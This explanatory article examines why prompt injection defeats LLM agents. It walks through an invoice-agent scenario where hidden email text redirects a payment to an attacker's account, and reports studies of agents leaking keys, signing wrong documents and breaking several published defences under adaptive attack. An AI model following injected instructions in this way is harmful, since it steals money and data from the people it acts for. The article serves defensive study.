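# Why cryptography and access control do not stop prompt injection in LLM agents, and what containment can achieve

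## LLM agents and how hostile text reaches their reasoning

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools that let it read a mailbox, query a database, edit files or make a payment. It acts with the permissions of the person or company it works for. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

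In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text that an LLM agent will read, and the text leads the model to follow the writer's instructions instead of the user's. The attacker does not have to steal a password, because the agent already has the permissions the attacker wants. Cryptographic signatures and access control govern who may send a message and which operations the agent may perform, but they do not control what the model concludes from a message after reading it.

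### The agent loop

The model never executes anything itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, a developer describes to the model which operations exist and what inputs they take, the model produces a structured request for one of them, and ordinary software carries the request out. One pass of the loop has four steps:

1. Software assembles the context, which is the single sequence of text the model reads. It contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), descriptions of the tools, the user's request and anything that earlier passes produced.
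2. The model reads the context and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call.
3. Software outside the model runs the call, using the agent's credentials.
4. The same software adds the result to the context, and the next pass begins.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles its context. Each item in the context has a role, such as system, developer or user, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. When a tool returns output, Codex appends it to the existing prompt and queries the model again. Text added on the second pass is therefore still there on the twentieth, unless the context has grown so long that Codex replaces it with a summary.

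In Anthropic's API, the result of a tool call goes to the model in a message with the user's role, so a stranger's email fetched by a mail tool arrives in the same type of message as the user's own request. The block containing the email is labeled as tool output, but the label is also input to the model, and models do not reliably separate instructions from data.

Step 2 is the reasoning layer, where the model interprets its context and chooses the next action. Steps 1, 3 and 4 are conventional software, with rules that an engineer can write down and test.

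### Direct and indirect injection

Willison (2022) coined the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had published examples in which text submitted for translation made GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, drop the translation and do something else. Willison traced the problem to developers' practice of appending the user's input to a prompt they had written beforehand. He compared it with SQL injection, an old flaw in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes part of the input as a command.

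In Goodside's examples, the person typing was also the attacker, which is called direct injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that someone else writes and that reach the model in content it retrieves while working. The demonstrations included Bing's chat assistant, which then ran on GPT-4 and could read the web page open in the user's browser. Hidden text on the page was enough to steer the assistant. The paper also describes how an attacker can send hostile text by email instead of waiting for someone to find it.

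The products in those demonstrations are long out of date, but the distinction still applies. Indirect injection requires no access to the channel between user and agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to place content where the agent will encounter it, such as in a document, a database record or an online service's response. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the attack may not require a user to be present. For example, an agent that processes a mailbox every night will read any message in it, including an attacker's.

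Direct and indirect injection also differ in their stakes. A user who injects instructions into his own agent may get round the operator's rules, but he is mostly using his own permissions. An indirect attacker uses someone else's, which makes the agent what security researchers call a confused deputy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chatbots from agents on this basis, treating harmful chatbot output as a failure of content and harmful agent actions as a failure of authorisation. The term "authorisation" needs some care, because the agent typically does have permission for the action, even though its user does not want it taken.

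### The invoice agent

Suppose a company's accounts department runs an invoice agent. The agent can read the mailbox where suppliers send their invoices. It can look up orders and suppliers' bank details in a ledger but cannot edit the ledger. It can also send mail from the department's address and pay up to 5,000 euros per invoice without human approval. The payment tool takes an amount and an account number, and accepts any account number.

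An email arrives from a supplier, Harlow Paper, with an invoice for 3,200 euros. The email also contains text that a person reading it on a screen would not see, with an instruction to replace Harlow's bank account details with an attacker's. The text may be there because a stranger imitated Harlow's address, an intruder is using Harlow's real mailbox, or a clerk at Harlow pasted in material from elsewhere without checking it closely.

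A clerk now asks the agent to deal with the morning's invoices, and the loop runs as follows:

1. Software assembles the context from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the clerk's request. The operator and the user wrote all of it.
2. The model requests the new mail. Software fetches Harlow's email and adds it to the context, hidden text included.
3. The model requests Harlow's entry in the ledger. The order exists, 3,200 euros are due, and the entry lists a bank account. The context now holds two account numbers for the same supplier.
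4. The model requests a payment of 3,200 euros, and it has to put one of the two numbers into the request. If the hidden text has persuaded it, this is the attacker's.
5. The payment software confirms that the agent may make payments and that the amount is under the limit. It sends the money.
6. The confirmation enters the context, and the model writes to the clerk that it has paid Harlow's invoice.

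A model may well ignore the hidden text at step 4. If it follows the text, no other component will detect the attack, because the agent's credentials are genuine and each request has the right form. The attack succeeds in the reasoning layer, while the rest of the system works as designed.

The company cannot keep the hostile text away from the model, because the text arrives in email that the agent has to read. To pay an invoice, the agent must also let the email influence what it does, since the amount and due date come from the same message as the hidden request. The subject of the request is not suspicious in itself, because suppliers do change banks and announce it by email. A rule that the agent must disregard everything in its mail would protect the company completely, but the agent could no longer process invoices.

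### What the attacker can and cannot do

Narisetty and colleagues remark that people often disagree about whether a defence works because they have different attackers in mind. The attacker their paper specifies is now the usual one in research on these defences. He controls the content of at least one untrusted channel, knows how the system works, including its defences, and can revise his text until it gets past them. He does not control the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) or the software that enforces the rules. For a discussion of cryptography, we should also assume that he holds no secret keys.

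In the invoice agent's case, the attacker can put anything in an email and can try repeatedly. He may have bought the same product to practise on. He cannot forge the bank's signature, retrain the model or raise the payment limit. The intruder in Harlow's mailbox is this kind of attacker, since he can send mail through Harlow's account without having a signing key.

We assume that the attacker knows the defences, because a company cannot check what he knows and so cannot rely on his ignorance.

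The system prompt and what the user types are trusted. Everything else in the context is untrusted, including web pages, files, tool results, stored memory and the output of other agents. The weak spot is the user's own input, because people paste text they didn't write. Greshake and colleagues described users who copy text from an attacker's website and paste it into the model's input themselves. The sensible test is whether someone other than the user or operator could have written the text, even if the user entered it.

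A defender has to protect both the integrity of the agent's actions and the confidentiality of the data it can reach. The Harlow email threatens integrity, but a different email could cause the agent to leak data, since the ledger holds every supplier's bank details and the agent can send mail.

This threat model deliberately excludes stolen keys, a model corrupted in training and a break-in at the payment software, though all are real dangers. Indirect injection works even when the keys, the model and the payment software are intact, which makes it hard for cryptography and access control to stop.

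### Injection outside the laboratory

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on the public web. It searched Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. Google used pattern matching to find candidates and its Gemini model to sort them by apparent intent, and then people checked what remained. Most of the raw matches were harmless, often articles and research papers about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and notices meant to keep AI agents off a site. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, and these were crude, mostly the work of individuals who seemed to be experimenting. The number of malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers.

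In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of the same archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in a million. This is a lower bound, because they searched for known phrasings and would have missed disguised or non-English ones. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. About 70% of these were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. Many came from site owners who wanted to confuse, detect or turn away automated readers, and only 13 tried to extract data.

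The researchers then gave 100 of the injections to 13 models in a summarising task. When the models received the page as plain text, they followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs, and the small models did so in 8%. When the page kept its formatting code, the overall rate fell to 1.1%, probably because the code shows that the text was hidden. A mail tool that converts emails to plain text would presumably remove the same clue. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

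These rates are not estimates of the risk to an invoice agent. The models in the test had no tools, and nobody had tailored the texts to them, so a determined attacker could succeed more often. A crawl of the public web also doesn't cover email. The two studies show that people are planting instructions for AI systems in ordinary content, mostly for petty reasons so far. They don't show how often anyone does this by email to steal from a bank account.

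Hostile text can also reach agents through the tools themselves, though the evidence for this is thinner. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and the descriptions of those tools enter the agent's context before it starts work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security vendor Ox Security found injection or "tool poisoning" (tampering with tools to mislead agents) in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged. This figure covers only servers already under suspicion, so it does not give a rate for MCP servers in general, and Ox Security has a commercial interest in reporting such problems.

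### The available controls

Several kinds of control apply to the Harlow email, at different points in the loop. Signatures can show which account or server sent the email and that nobody altered it on the way. Permission checks determine whether the agent may make a payment at all, and up to what amount. Separated planning fixes the agent's steps before the model reads the email, so the email cannot add new ones. A sandbox confines the agent's programs to certain files and network addresses. Detectors search incoming text for planted instructions, or monitor the agent's behaviour for signs that it has followed them. Damage limits, such as a daily ceiling on payments or a delay before money leaves for a new account, cap the company's losses when an attack succeeds.

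## Why a language model does not reliably separate instructions from data

The invoice agent fails at the step where the model selects which account number to use. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which engineers have known how to prevent for years. The same remedy does not work for a language model, because databases and models process input differently.

### What a parameterised query guarantees

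Suppose a program looks up a supplier's bank account in the ledger. It sends the database a command in SQL, a language with a fixed grammar. A parser uses that grammar to break the command into parts before the database runs it.

SQL injection works because a programmer has carelessly pasted untrusted input, such as a supplier's name, into a command, and the parser cannot distinguish that input from the programmer's own text.

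A careful programmer uses a parameterised query, which has a placeholder where the name belongs:

`SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`

The database parses this text first, which fixes the query's structure as one lookup in one table, comparing one column with one value. The name arrives separately. The database compares it with the stored names without parsing it, so a name full of SQL commands matches no supplier.

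This protection covers every input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, because the database never checks whether a name looks malicious. Narisetty and colleagues point to the same pattern in other old flaws. Engineers stopped relying on recognising hostile input and changed how the machine handled all input. They contained buffer overflows, in which input spills into memory that controls the program, partly by marking memory as non-executable. They contained cross-site scripting, in which one visitor's text runs as code in another's browser, by encoding the text so that the browser only displays it.

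English has no grammar that separates instructions from data. Whether a sentence is an instruction depends on who wrote it, for whom and why. An honest invoice is a request that the agent is supposed to act on. A sentence stating that Harlow has a new bank account contains no instruction, yet it could achieve the attacker's goal. Even a perfect detector of instructions would therefore leave the agent to decide which facts to believe. A parameterised query doesn't solve that problem either, since the database will look up the wrong supplier if given the wrong name, but it does guarantee that a name cannot turn a lookup into a deletion. A model on its own has no equivalent guarantee, although software around the model can fix the agent's plan before any email arrives.

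### The NCSC's argument

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous if taken too far. He had noticed that security professionals with web experience often assumed they already knew the problem and how to fix it.

He argues that a database executes instructions and stores or compares data, so a defence can enforce the difference between them. A language model performs the same operation on everything in its context, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. Developers can look for injections, train the model to give instructions priority, or mark which text is data, but he sees all three methods as imposing a distinction that the technology doesn't have. He concludes that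 prompt injection may never be preventable in the way SQL injection is.

He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy. Programmers can usually fix this problem in conventional software, but he calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because no repair removes the weakness. Developers should therefore aim to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong choice for it.

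Several recommendations follow:

- Designers should assume that a successful attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and should limit those tools with conventional software.
- While the model is reading someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person has.
- Marking untrusted text can make attacks harder, but blocking known phrases is a poor method because attackers can reword them endlessly.
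- Operators should keep detailed logs, since an attacker will probably need several tries, and failed tool calls may give him away.

The rule about privileges severely restricts the invoice agent. Harlow has no right to make payments from the company's account, so the agent would have none either while reading Harlow's email. Another person or system would have to release the money.

The NCSC post also describes the history of SQL injection. Researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of their owners had dealt with the flaw. Better defaults came after a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies are now building LLMs into their products without dealing with prompt injection.

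A model that only predicts the next token can still learn to treat text differently depending on the markers around it, and developers train models to do so. But because the model only predicts tokens, nothing in how it works enforces the difference. Experiments are needed to measure how well a particular model has learned to make this distinction.

### Measuring the separation

In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure this separation. They treat the model as having two inputs, one for instructions and one for data, and insert a short extra task, the probe, into one or the other. In their example, the model has to judge the sentiment of a text about a failed product launch, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe.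 It should do so when the probe is among the instructions, but not when the probe is in the text.

The separation score is the share of probes that the model does not answer when they appear in the data, counting only probes that it answers when they appear in the instructions. A model that joined its two inputs into one string would score about zero. A separate utility score measures how often the model answers probes in the instructions, because a model that ignores everything would otherwise look safe.

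The data set has 9,160 cases with harmless probes, so the scores reflect models confusing data with instructions even without an attacker. Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% when the researchers put the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. GPT-4 scored 20.8%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family, and often did worse. The researchers suspect that stronger models more often follow both the instructions and the probe because they are more able to do both at once.

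They then tried to improve the scores. Telling GPT-4 which block was data raised its score to 95.3%. However, GPT-4 had helped to write the test cases, and it still answered hundreds of probes that it should not have answered. The same method did not improve the score of Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. After fine-tuning, one of them, Llama-2, answered only 16.5% of the probes it was supposed to answer.

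These models are obsolete, and their scores do not describe current models. The trade-off between separation and usefulness remained a concern in later work, because a developer can always make a model safer by making it ignore more of what it reads.

### What training can do

Developers now train models to make this distinction in two main ways. One is to teach an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's system prompt outranks the user's request and both outrank whatever a tool returns. The other is adversarial training, in which developers plant injections in practice tasks and adjust the model's weights until it completes the user's task and ignores the planted one. Learning to refuse is not enough, because an agent that stops work whenever an email looks suspicious resists the attack but does not pay Harlow.

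Both methods leave the model with a learned tendency, which may be strong or weak. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, comes with an instruction hierarchy, but He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, hijacked the model in 50% of 40 test tasks with one automated attacker and in 92.5% with another.

How strong a defence appears depends on how it is attacked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences. For most of them, the original evaluations had found attack success rates (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) close to zero. Those evaluations had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks, or general-purpose attack software not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with the defence in mind and revises when they fail. They gave the automated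 attackers a large computing budget and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

Of the twelve defences, some add wording to the prompt, some train the model, some place a separate filter before or after it, and two run a check whose details the attacker supposedly doesn't know. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to obtain forbidden output.

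| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Prompt wording | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | every case bypassed |
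| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-wording defences in the first row and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The table does not rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's own test set and the tests differ in difficulty. They also gave the attacker generous conditions. Against the filters, for example, the automated attacker could see the filter's confidence score for each attempt, which a stranger emailing an accounts department could not. Such conditions are standard in security research, which aims to find out whether a defence can be broken at all. The results don't predict how often ordinary criminals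 would succeed, but they show that a low success rate for old attacks is poor evidence that a defence is safe against new ones.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can send another email. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model, which Anthropic released in 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts, which is a little too high, and 99% after a hundred, which is far too high.

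Narisetty and colleagues misattribute these figures to coding tests with Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 (the safety report that accompanies the model) gives quite different coding results for Shade, with 0.3% to 0.7% for one attempt and 10.0% to 17.5% for 200. The test with one, ten and a hundred attempts was Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART). The card charts ART results for indirect injection alone and also for a wider set that includes direct injection and jailbreaks, so the three figures may not measure indirect injection alone.

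The gap between 63% and 99% arises because the attempts were not independent. Some targets are much easier than others, and a target that has resisted twenty attacks is probably one of the harder ones. Consider a simple model in which 37% of targets resist every attack in the test and each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. The average success rate is then the reported 4.7% for a single attempt, rising to 34% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. Other assumptions might fit these three numbers equally well, but they would also have to include large differences between targets.

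A company therefore cannot infer its own risk from the average. In this model, an attacker has an even chance of success after nine emails if the company's agent is one of the vulnerable targets. Against the other targets, the first hundred emails all fail, though a later one might succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure may also do better than the attacks in ART, which worked through a fixed list.

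### Current figures

Developers have made large improvements since then. Anthropic stopped using ART because its models were close to the best possible score. In July 2026 it reported results for Claude Opus 5 on a newer test, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in which an attacker uses an injection to try to cause irreversible harm, such as an unintended payment, and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models.

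| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

The first row comes from a different test, so it does not show how much Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.5. The IPI comparison also included Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% after 15 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable version of Sol, at 43.9%. A developer reported these figures for its own model and its competitors'. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so nobody had adapted them to Opus 5.

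Anthropic also ran Shade against the model in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, and no additional safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 of 8,000. These successes were all in 13 scenarios, whereas independent attempts with the same success rate would have broken about 27 scenarios. When Anthropic added probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, the number of broken scenarios fell to four.

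The same attacker broke 23 scenarios in the same mode when the target was Opus 4.8. Shade had practised on these scenarios, but against earlier models, so this was a weaker test than an attack optimised directly against Opus 5. In other ways the test was harsher than real life, where, as Anthropic points out, an attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt.

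### The case for optimism

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. With only 129 scenarios, the true success rate in scenarios of the same kind could still be as high as about 2%.

In tests where the model operated a computer through its screen, Anthropic found no successful attack on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even after 200 attempts per scenario. VentureBeat reports that in such a setting, attacks on its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a coding environment, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded. Anthropic had announced that it would develop stronger attacks after Opus 4.5's perfect score, so Opus 4.6 may have faced a harder test. All the published rates after 200 attempts in these computer-use tests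 are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 scenarios, each shifting the result by about seven percentage points.

An attack success rate of zero can also mean that the agent never read the attack. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) recorded no successful attacks against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, while attacks on an older small model from OpenAI succeeded in up to 60% of trials. This was partly because Haiku often answered without calling any tools, so it never read the injected text.

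He and colleagues provide the strongest support for further training. They first found that, contrary to a common assumption, training on attacks from the program that found more successful injections produced the weaker defence in three of four comparisons. On a small model, one program broke 68.75% of the practice tasks and another broke 33.39%. After training on the first program's attacks, the most effective of three attacks still succeeded on 47.5% of 40 new tasks, compared with 27.5% after training on the second's. A likely explanation is that the programs had found a few techniques that worked and kept rewording them, so the model learned to resist only those.

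The researchers' own method, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacking program for finding new ones. The researchers then train the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request.

On fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public test set of agent tasks with planted injections, the average attack success rate fell below 0.5% for both small models tested. Against the more effective of two attackers that could revise their texts, the rate fell from 17.5% to 2.5% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. The trained agents did about as well as before on ordinary tasks without an attack, with changes ranging from a drop of one percentage point to a gain of three. Zverev and colleagues' fine-tuned models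 lost much more performance when trained to separate instructions from data, so separation evidently does not always require so large a loss.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose the test's 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model, which makes the low rates more impressive. However, the attackers ran on a small language model, had about 250 attempts per task and received no instructions tailored to PIPETTE, so stronger attackers might succeed more often.

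Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded at most 12.5% of the time in this study, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against it, which suggests how much a stronger attacker can matter. The difference may be partly due to the small Llama model used here, which completes fewer than half of its ordinary tasks and may not be capable enough to complete an attacker's tasks either. Even so, 10% may not be the most a determined attacker could achieve against PIPETTE.

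### No guarantee is different from constant failure

The evidence supports the claim that current models offer no guarantee against prompt injection, but they do not always fail. Opus 5 withstood all 200 attempts in 27 of Shade's 40 coding scenarios. Narisetty and colleagues, who are sceptical of defences inside the model, draw the same distinction and accept that such defences are useful as one layer among several.

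Even a low attack success rate does not guarantee that a model will keep instructions separate from data, because no component of the model enforces the boundary and tests cover only the attacks that somebody tried. A better model lowers the rate but still provides no guarantee. A new architecture might provide one, and Zverev and colleagues suspect that a real solution will need a new architecture, but none of the measurements here come from such a model.

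Whether a low failure rate is good enough depends on what the agent can do and how many agents an attacker can reach. One failure in 500 is acceptable for an assistant that summarises newspaper articles. Suppose the invoice agent has the same rate, 0.2% per attempt, and a criminal sends one email each to 10,000 companies using similar agents. The criminal would expect 20 payments of 3,200 euros, or 64,000 euros in total. The outcomes would not be independent here either. If the companies all use the same product, a text that works on one agent will probably work on many others, so the criminal may well get nothing, or far more than 20 payments.

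## What signatures and provenance records prove

Training a model to resist prompt injection stops most attacks, but with no guarantee. Digital signatures do guarantee protection against forgery, even when an attacker tries repeatedly, so several research groups have built systems that sign an agent's prompts, messages and memory. How much these systems help depends on what a valid signature proves.

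### The check and its result

A signer, such as Harlow Paper, generates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Signing software combines the private key with a message to produce a short string of bytes, the signature. Anyone can then run a check:

`Verify(public key, message, signature) → valid or invalid`

Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, and altering a signed message makes its signature invalid. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (*Signed but Not Safe*, 2026) made 900 one-byte changes to signed messages between agents and tried 600 signatures made with the wrong agent's key, and the signature check rejected all 1,500.

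A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the private key signed these exact bytes. It doesn't show who used the key, who wrote the text, or whether the text is true or harmless. It also doesn't determine how a model will interpret the text, because software checks the signature before the model reads anything, and the model then receives the same words it would have received without one. The software can add a note that the signature is valid, but the model receives that note as more text in its context.

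A provenance record lists where a piece of data came from and what it passed through, and signatures make any change to that list detectable. For the Harlow email, the record might state that Harlow's server sent the message and that the mail tool fetched it at 9:02. The record can be accurate even if the email contains hidden instructions. Software outside the model can use the record to enforce a rule, such as never taking an account number from an email, but the company then depends on someone having written the right rule.

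Encryption and hardware attestation do not stop prompt injection either. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message in transit, and the usual protocols also detect changes to it, but the agent still decrypts and reads any hostile text in the message. In hardware attestation, a chip computes and signs a fingerprint of the software a machine has loaded, so that a remote party can confirm that the machine is running the approved program. This protects against someone substituting a doctored model or payment program, but the invoice agent can pay the attacker while running exactly the versions the company approved.

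### A hijacked mailbox

Suppose Harlow's mail server signs all outgoing mail, as many mail servers do, and the company rejects any message from Harlow's address without a valid signature. This stops a stranger who forges Harlow's address, but not the intruder in Harlow's real mailbox, because Harlow's server signs the intruder's email like any other.

A personal key on a card in the clerk's pocket would stop this intruder, but not a dishonest clerk. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a legitimate key holder signs a malicious policy for a system of agents. The software that enforces policies cannot distinguish the malicious policy from a proper one. The work recommends giving the keys to different people and requiring two of them to approve. This makes the fraud harder to commit, but does not make it easier to recognise.

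Payment protocols for agents have the same gap. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) produces signed records, called mandates, of what the user wants, what is in the cart and what the user will pay. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested AP2 with merchants whose identity the protocol had authenticated but whose product descriptions were hostile. The signatures were valid throughout the tests. On the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default, the descriptions led the agent to assemble a cart that differed from what the user had been shown in 56% of trials. In another attack, a single factual claim about stock or how products were related made the agent switch to a more expensive item in 73.3% of trials.

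The factual claim worked on all seventeen Google models tested, at varying rates, but only 1.2% of the time on one model from another company. The signatures were the same for all of them, so resistance depends on the model, not the signatures.

Louck and colleagues also built a defence that compares each line of the cart with the listing the user saw. It blocked the altered carts without false alarms. It could not block the more expensive item, because that cart matched its listing. The system therefore asks the user to confirm any spending that the original request did not authorise. AP2's security document describes preventing prompt injection as "infeasible", and the protocol relies on limits written into the mandates. But Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for purchases with a user present wrote no such limits.

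### A stranger's words in a signed message

A clerk at Harlow might paste a paragraph from a freight company's website into an email without noticing hidden text in it. The signature covers the whole email, so it shows that Harlow sent the hidden text, even though Harlow didn't write it or know about it.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when foreign text gets into material that an agent then signs. In their system, a coordinating agent lists the requirements in a user's request, each with a verbatim quotation from the request and a formal condition that software can check. The software signs the list with the coordinator's key, other agents work from it, and the software then checks their decision against it. The tasks were synthetic requests about IT access, financial approvals and new vendors.

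In some runs, the researchers attacked this system by altering a requirement in the finished list on its way to the other agents. In others, they added one hostile line to the request before the coordinator read it. The table shows how often the system went ahead with a decision that broke one of the user's real requirements.

| Model | No attack, signed list | List altered in transit: unsigned | List altered in transit: signed | Hostile line in request: unsigned | Hostile line in request: signed |
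|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 79.2% | 0% | 41.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.1% | 50.0% | 0% | 80.6% | 63.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 16.7% | 91.7% | 0% | 100% | 97.2% |

Signing prevented all bad decisions from lists altered in transit, but it did so by stopping the system, which also left the user's task undone. It made little difference against the hostile line. The signature cannot have caused the larger gap for GPT-OSS-20B, since both versions used the same corrupted lists. The researchers attribute that gap to variation in the models' later answers.

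Under this attack, every bad decision based on a signed list came from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. Requiring each item to quote the request did not help, because the hostile line was by then part of the request. These are small models, but GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer one, behaved similarly in an exploratory run of 12 tasks, where bad decisions from signed lists rose from 8.3% to 75%.

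The obvious fix is to check the list before signing it. Chen and colleagues wrote checks that include separating the user's own words from forwarded text and looking for requirements missing from the list. On the recorded runs, the checks blocked every bad decision that the hostile line had caused, but they also refused 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of harmless requests on the three models. These results are a best case, because the researchers based the checks' word lists partly on the attack texts.

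### A misled agent with its own key

The company might also give the invoice agent a signing key, so that the payment software accepts requests only from the agent. If the agent follows the hidden text, it requests a payment to the attacker's account and signs the request. The payment software correctly accepts the signature as valid, because the agent did make the request.

Keeping a signing key in hardware stops an agent from disclosing it, but an attacker may still get the agent to sign the wrong document with it. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, planted injections in documents that three models read while carrying out signing tasks. When the private key was in an ordinary file, the agents disclosed it in 8 of 36 trials. With a hardware keystore, the key never leaves the device and the agent can only ask for signatures. But in 16 of 72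 other trials (22%), with the key in a keystore and the other checks switched off, the agents got the wrong document signed. That rate is not typical, because the researchers had told the agents to follow all instructions and left out of the total a fourth model that resisted almost every attack.

The remedy was to have the operator register a fingerprint of the correct document before the agent read anything. The keystore software then refused to sign any other document, and none of the 72 attempts succeeded. This works when someone knows in advance exactly what the agent should sign. The company cannot fingerprint a payment whose amount will come from an invoice nobody has opened yet, so in such cases the system asks a person to approve the signature.

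When the user is away, AP2 lets the shopping agent sign the final mandates with its own key, within limits the user signed earlier. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analysed the protocol assuming that attackers could not forge any signature. They still identified 48 threats and demonstrated attacks covering all eight they rated high risk. Many inputs that shape a purchase, including catalogue data and tool results, reach the agent before it signs the final mandates, and the signatures do not protect them.

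### Authenticated prompts and hash-chained context

In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) do more than sign finished messages. They accept that nobody can make a language model deterministic, and they place deterministic checks between the model and its tools.

Their authenticated prompt is a signed record with the text of an instruction, a reference to the prompt it came from (its parent) and a policy. The user's request is the root. Whenever the agent works out a next step, it creates a child prompt and signs it, and the software computes the child's policy from those of the parent, the tool and the organisation:

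- The child may use a resource only if all three policies allow it, so its allowed set is the intersection of theirs.
- The child may not use a resource if any of the three denies it, so its denied set is the union of theirs.
- Where the policies set limits, such as read-only access or a maximum rate, the strictest limit applies.

Authenticated context protects the agent's working memory with a hash chain. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same one. After each tool call, the software computes a new fingerprint from the previous one, the signature on the call and the result:

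`H(n+1) = SHA256(H(n) ‖ signature on call ‖ result)`

Each fingerprint depends on everything before it, so later inserting, deleting or editing an entry causes a mismatch. A sequence number stops attackers from reusing old requests.

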